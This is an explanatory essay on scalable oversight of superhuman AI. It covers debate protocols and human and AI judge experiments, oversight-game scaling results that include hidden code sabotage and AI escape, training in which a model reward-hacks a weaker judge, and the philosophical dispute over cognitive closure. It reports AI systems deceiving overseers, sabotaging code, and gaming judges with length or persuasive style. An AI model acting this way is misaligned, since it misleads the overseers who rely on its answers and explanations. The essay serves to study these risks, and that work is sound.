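The prover gets a small initial reward if the estimator thinks the prover's answer is probably right. After that, the prover gains points only by correctly saying which way the estimator is wrong. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can do no better than pick a claim at random. That claim is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover tries the same trick again, the error falls to about 1 point. Hiding the mistake no longer helps the prover, because it has to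 find the mistake to win.

An honest prover must now be able to answer every smaller claim it makes, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ should be small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support, for which $\rho$ is 4. If an argument needs all ten of its claims to be true, $\rho$ is 10. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than long arguments in which every step must be correct.

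When a correct argument isn't stable, the protocol rejects it. This is a safe mistake, but it means an overseer would turn down some of a superhuman system's best answers. The estimator's work also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims, which is about a billion for ten claims. The original definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and three of the researchers later corrected it. Nobody yet knows how many real decisions have arguments that meet these conditions.

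### Do debates help real judges?

Early experiments with people and language models had mixed results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) found no benefit from showing people one argument for each of two answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tried longer debates about stories that only the debaters had read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between people, and 74% after questioning one person who argued for a single answer. With AI debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after questioning a single AI, so debate made no clear difference.

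Questioning a single adviser in this way is called *consultancy*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people normally do this when deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. It is risky, since human advisers who argued for the wrong answer in the 2023 experiments fooled the judge 40% of the time.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text the judges couldn't see, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much weaker benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters could. This suggests that debate had helped partly by giving judges quotations from the hidden text. Lacking access to a text is a different problem from being unable to follow an argument because it is too hard.

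The hard-argument case now has better evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let judges see everything. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a critic said whether each solution was right, and a weaker model judged the solution. Adding the critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings, by between 7 and 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, where adding the critic made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge only summarised the objections. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a capable critic can help an overseer who checks its objections.

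Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific topics, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas with a single AI adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks, because the group started ten points lower and ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Panels that voted, with more weight for confident members, reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

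### How success changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues measured what happens as the gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to catch it. They measured the gap between models in Elo points, using ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. By the usual Elo formula, a player 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. For an overseer 400 points behind, they estimated these chances of success:

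| Game | What the overseer does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. A random player almost never wins the others.

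These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediaries, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to work. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of working, the whole chain has a 59% chance. Engels and colleagues found that a chain often beat a single large step, but the chance of success still generally fell as the capability gap grew.

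The fall was steeper in some games than in others. In debates, judges improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at winning. In the sabotage game, saboteurs gained more from general ability than inspectors did. Stronger models' sabotage was more likely to work, but it wasn't better hidden. The models were all from 2025 or earlier and were following instructions to deceive, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's systems. The games also tested whether the overseer reached the right verdict, not whether anyone's explanation was faithful.

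### Convincing without being faithful

Overseers may not notice when explanations get worse, because a more capable system is also better at finding explanations that they will accept. Suppose an overseer sees through 95% of false explanations. A system that can write only one gets past her 5% of the time. A system that can write 100 different ones and predict her reaction to each will almost certainly have a convincing one to offer:

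$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

The overseer is as careful as before, but the explanations that reach her are far more convincing and no more faithful.

Training can produce this even if the system doesn't intend it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model, the judge, approved its solution. As training went on, the judge approved more of the solutions while fewer of them were correct. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge, which is direct evidence that a larger capability gap can make the problem worse.

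Kenton and colleagues then also trained the same model to act as a critic. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they trained it using the correct answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time simply by writing at length. They fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain its criticisms clearly.

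Style also sways people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. The researchers kept the facts of each story the same but rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to include jargon or bad logic, or to lean on first impressions. Verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 points, and the researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge. The debaters were ordinary language models, and a system that had studied its overseer might sway people much more.

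Rewarding only correct answers avoids this incentive, but Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model only to get mathematics problems right can make its solutions harder for people to follow. They made the solutions clearer by training the model to write ones that a smaller model could check. Elasky and colleagues note, though, that this method aims at readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

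A wider capability gap doesn't necessarily make deceptive explanations harder to catch. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics. Whether explanations become less faithful in practice may therefore depend on whether developers use each new model's ability as much for criticism as for persuasion.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

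All these methods let an overseer judge answers that she doesn't understand. Philosophers disagree about whether there are answers that people could never understand.

Colin McGinn argues that there are probably some concepts people can't grasp. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if human minds had no limits. He calls this *cognitive closure*, and thinks it prevents people from understanding how the mind relates to the brain. If he is right, a superhuman system might rely on concepts that no amount of teaching could convey to people.

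The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, who can understand anything that can be explained. An ordinary computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that minds capable of explanation are universal in a similar way. On this view, a superhuman AI system could think faster and remember more than people, but people could make up the difference with time and tools.

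The comparison with computers supports Deutsch less than it seems to, because a patient person with a pencil could carry out every step of a neural network's calculation and still have no idea why the answer was right. Understanding requires more than following the steps, and the dispute is about whether people can always supply what else is needed. McGinn's comparison with animals is also inconclusive, because monkeys have no writing, mathematics or science to extend what they can grasp.

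It is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle this. If grandmasters failed to learn one of AlphaZero's concepts after ten years of lessons, McGinn could say that they were incapable of grasping it, and Deutsch could say that they needed better lessons. An overseer can mostly leave the question open. Even if McGinn is right, she may be able to check an answer she could never understand, as the checker does with the two graphs. And she may need 20 years to understand a decision that she has to make within days, even if Deutsch is right that she could eventually understand it.
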